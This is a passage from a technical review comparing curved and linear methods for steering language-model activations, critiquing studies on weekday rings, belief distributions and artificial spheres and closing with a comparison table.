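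Curves are also useful when a concept has two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama long random walks on a five-by-five grid of words, where each step moves to a neighbouring word. After enough steps, the model predicts the neighbours of the current word, and its activations form a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of a surface fitted to the sheet shifted the predictions horizontally and left their vertical position almost unchanged, and moving along the other coordinate did the reverse. Moving along straight lines again produced jumps. The words and their positions were arbitrary, so the model can't have learned this arrangement in training, which makes the result more impressive than finding another ring for the weekdays.

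They report a similar result for a network that predicts video of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. These figures are less informative than they look because both curves come from the same activations. The researchers calculated the output, a set of probabilities for the car's position, from the distance between the activation and the average activation for each position. The predicted video frames are more independent evidence. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, while on the straight path it blurred and then jumped.

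In the weekday task, Wurgaft and colleagues make all of these edits in a late layer, on activations grouped by the correct answer. They acknowledge that this changes the output directly, and they leave intermediate variables for later work. Their results can show that a curve is a good way to control an answer, but not that the model used the curve to calculate it.

### Changing one belief and keeping another

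The weekday test used the curve to define what counted as natural. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Shape of Beliefs* by measuring a second quantity that should stay the same. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched that distribution, so both the mean and the standard deviation can be read from the output.

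Sarfati and colleagues recorded a model's activations for nine distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and found that the average activations formed a curve. They then tried to shift the model's distribution from a mean of 300 to 500 without changing its spread. Moving halfway along the straight line from the average activation for 300 to the one for 700 brought the mean to 500 but made the distribution much wider. Following a spline through the averages kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. An independent reproduction found the same contrast.

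This is a locality test, and the straight line fails it. The result doesn't follow from the task alone, though. The logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, are a linear function of the final activation apart from a rescaling step. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 100, the logit of the number n is −(n − mean)²/20,000, plus a constant. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives

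−(n − 500)²/20,000 + constant,

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. If the model's outputs were exact bell curves, a straight line between the logits would therefore have worked perfectly. The widening must come from how this network approximates those curves, perhaps far from their centres, and the rescaling. Another network could represent the same family of beliefs in a way that suits straight-line steering.

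In this experiment, linear probes could read the mean easily, but using them to change it was harder. They told the nine means apart with 87 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. However, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse the further a pair was from those values, and moving activations along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 again distorted the output. Sarfati and colleagues did better by changing the probe direction gradually as the mean moved, although this kept the spread steady only between about 300 and 500.

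They also tried to predict the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding two curves, one for each variable. This failed, so the two variables' contributions to the activations don't simply add, even though each variable can be varied along its own curve.

The comparison shares a weakness with the weekday test. The spline used nine labelled averages, including one at the target mean of 500, while the straight line used only two. Straight segments joining all nine averages would again be a better baseline. It would also be useful to withhold the average for 500 and check whether a spline through the other eight still keeps the spread near 100.

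### Turning up the curvature

If curved descriptions help because the activations are curved, their advantage should grow with the curvature. *Curveball Steering* tests this with artificial data consisting of two groups of points on a sphere, which a random linear map places in a 512-dimensional space. The sphere's radius is 10/κ, where κ ranges from 0.1 to 20, so a larger κ means a more sharply curved surface.

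Linear steering adds a vector of length α in the direction from one group's average to the other's. The curved method uses kernel PCA with a polynomial of degree two or three. It encodes the point, moves it a distance α in the direction between the group averages in the new coordinates, decodes the result and adds back the original reconstruction error. The curved method came closer to the target average than linear steering when κ was above 8. When κ was above 10, its points also stayed about three times closer to the surface.

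The trend is in the expected direction, but the step sizes make it hard to interpret. The radius falls from 100 to 0.5 as κ increases, while the range of α stays the same. Relative to the radius, a straight step of a given length is therefore 200 times larger at the curved end than at the flat end. Linear steering may do badly at the curved end partly because it overshoots. Values of α also aren't comparable between the two methods, because α is a length in the activation space for one and in the kernel space for the other. A fairer comparison would let each method use its own best α, or match how far the two methods move the activation.

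The paper also tests Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini on behaviours such as power-seeking and on the emotional tone of their answers. It reports better results than linear steering across the behaviours and for many of the emotional traits, and links the gains to higher curvature in the activations. It measures curvature with a distortion ratio, which compares distances along an autoencoder's decoded surface with straight-line distances between the codes.

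Those two distances are in different units. If the decoder maps a flat plane of codes to a flat plane of activations and makes every distance five times larger, the ratio is 5 although nothing is curved. If the decoder stretches some directions more than others, the ratio also varies between pairs of points. So a ratio above 1 is not enough to reject a flat description. The ratio for the weekday ring in the second section avoids this problem because both distances are in activation space. That kind of ratio would better predict which behaviours need curved steering.

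### A clear case for each side

The clearest win for a nonlinear description comes from the small recurrent networks of Róbert Csordás and others (2024), mentioned earlier, which store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a length. In a simplified version, the activation for the sequence "a, b" is

h = vₐ + 0.1·v_b,

where vₐ and v_b are the directions for the two symbols. The first symbol has length 1 and the second has length 0.1.

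Suppose we want to transplant only the first symbol. A flat transplant adds a projection of the difference between donor and base. The projection has to keep v_c − vₐ, the difference when the first symbol changes from a to c, but remove 0.1·(v_c − vₐ), the difference when the second symbol changes from a to c. No linear projection can do both, because one that keeps a vector also keeps any shorter copy of it. A nonlinear decoder can instead find the longest component, subtract it, and read the next symbol from the remainder.

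In this case the flat subspace's limitation is algebraic, so tuning can't remove it. Csordás and others found that linear interventions failed on their smallest networks, which relied only on this code, while larger networks had linear representations. The example therefore proves that networks can store variables nonlinearly, and suggests that they may do so when space is short. It doesn't show that large language models store variables this way.

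Unordered concepts are the clearest case for flat descriptions. Animals have no natural order and so no obvious curve to fit, and Appapogu and colleagues didn't apply the spline to them. Affine subspaces worked well on Gemma-3-1B, and their scores changed little between one dimension and 16. With the best of these methods, the answers also contained about 72 mentions of animals that were not in the fitting data. These results don't establish the true dimension of "animal" in the model, since random points around the average did nearly as well. But a few dimensions are enough for the task, and a curve would add parameters without a clear benefit.

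When a concept has only two values, the average activations for those values always lie on a line, so a curve through them can differ from the line only in how it describes the activations in between. Appapogu and colleagues note that a single direction is often enough to control whether a model refuses a request.

### The comparisons side by side

The last column of the table lists the changes that would do most to show whether curvature itself made the difference.

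| Study | Task | Better method | What was matched | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arad and colleagues | Locate attributes of cities | Alignment search with tanh, probably still a linear interface | Models, pairs, test data | Equal subspace size and tuning; untrained networks |
| Appapogu and colleagues | Generate text about weekdays | Affine, or a tie, when both miss some days | Prompts, judge, withheld days | Equal sampling rules; a test of the position on the curve |
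| Wurgaft and colleagues | Move an answer through ordered values | Spline | Start, end, prompts, number of steps | Equal edits; straight segments through the same averages |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Change a mean but not the spread | Spline | Model, start, direction of change | Straight segments; a withheld average at the target |
| *Curveball Steering* | Move between groups on artificial spheres | Kernel PCA, at high curvature | Data, nominal steering strength | Equal movement, or the best strength for each method |
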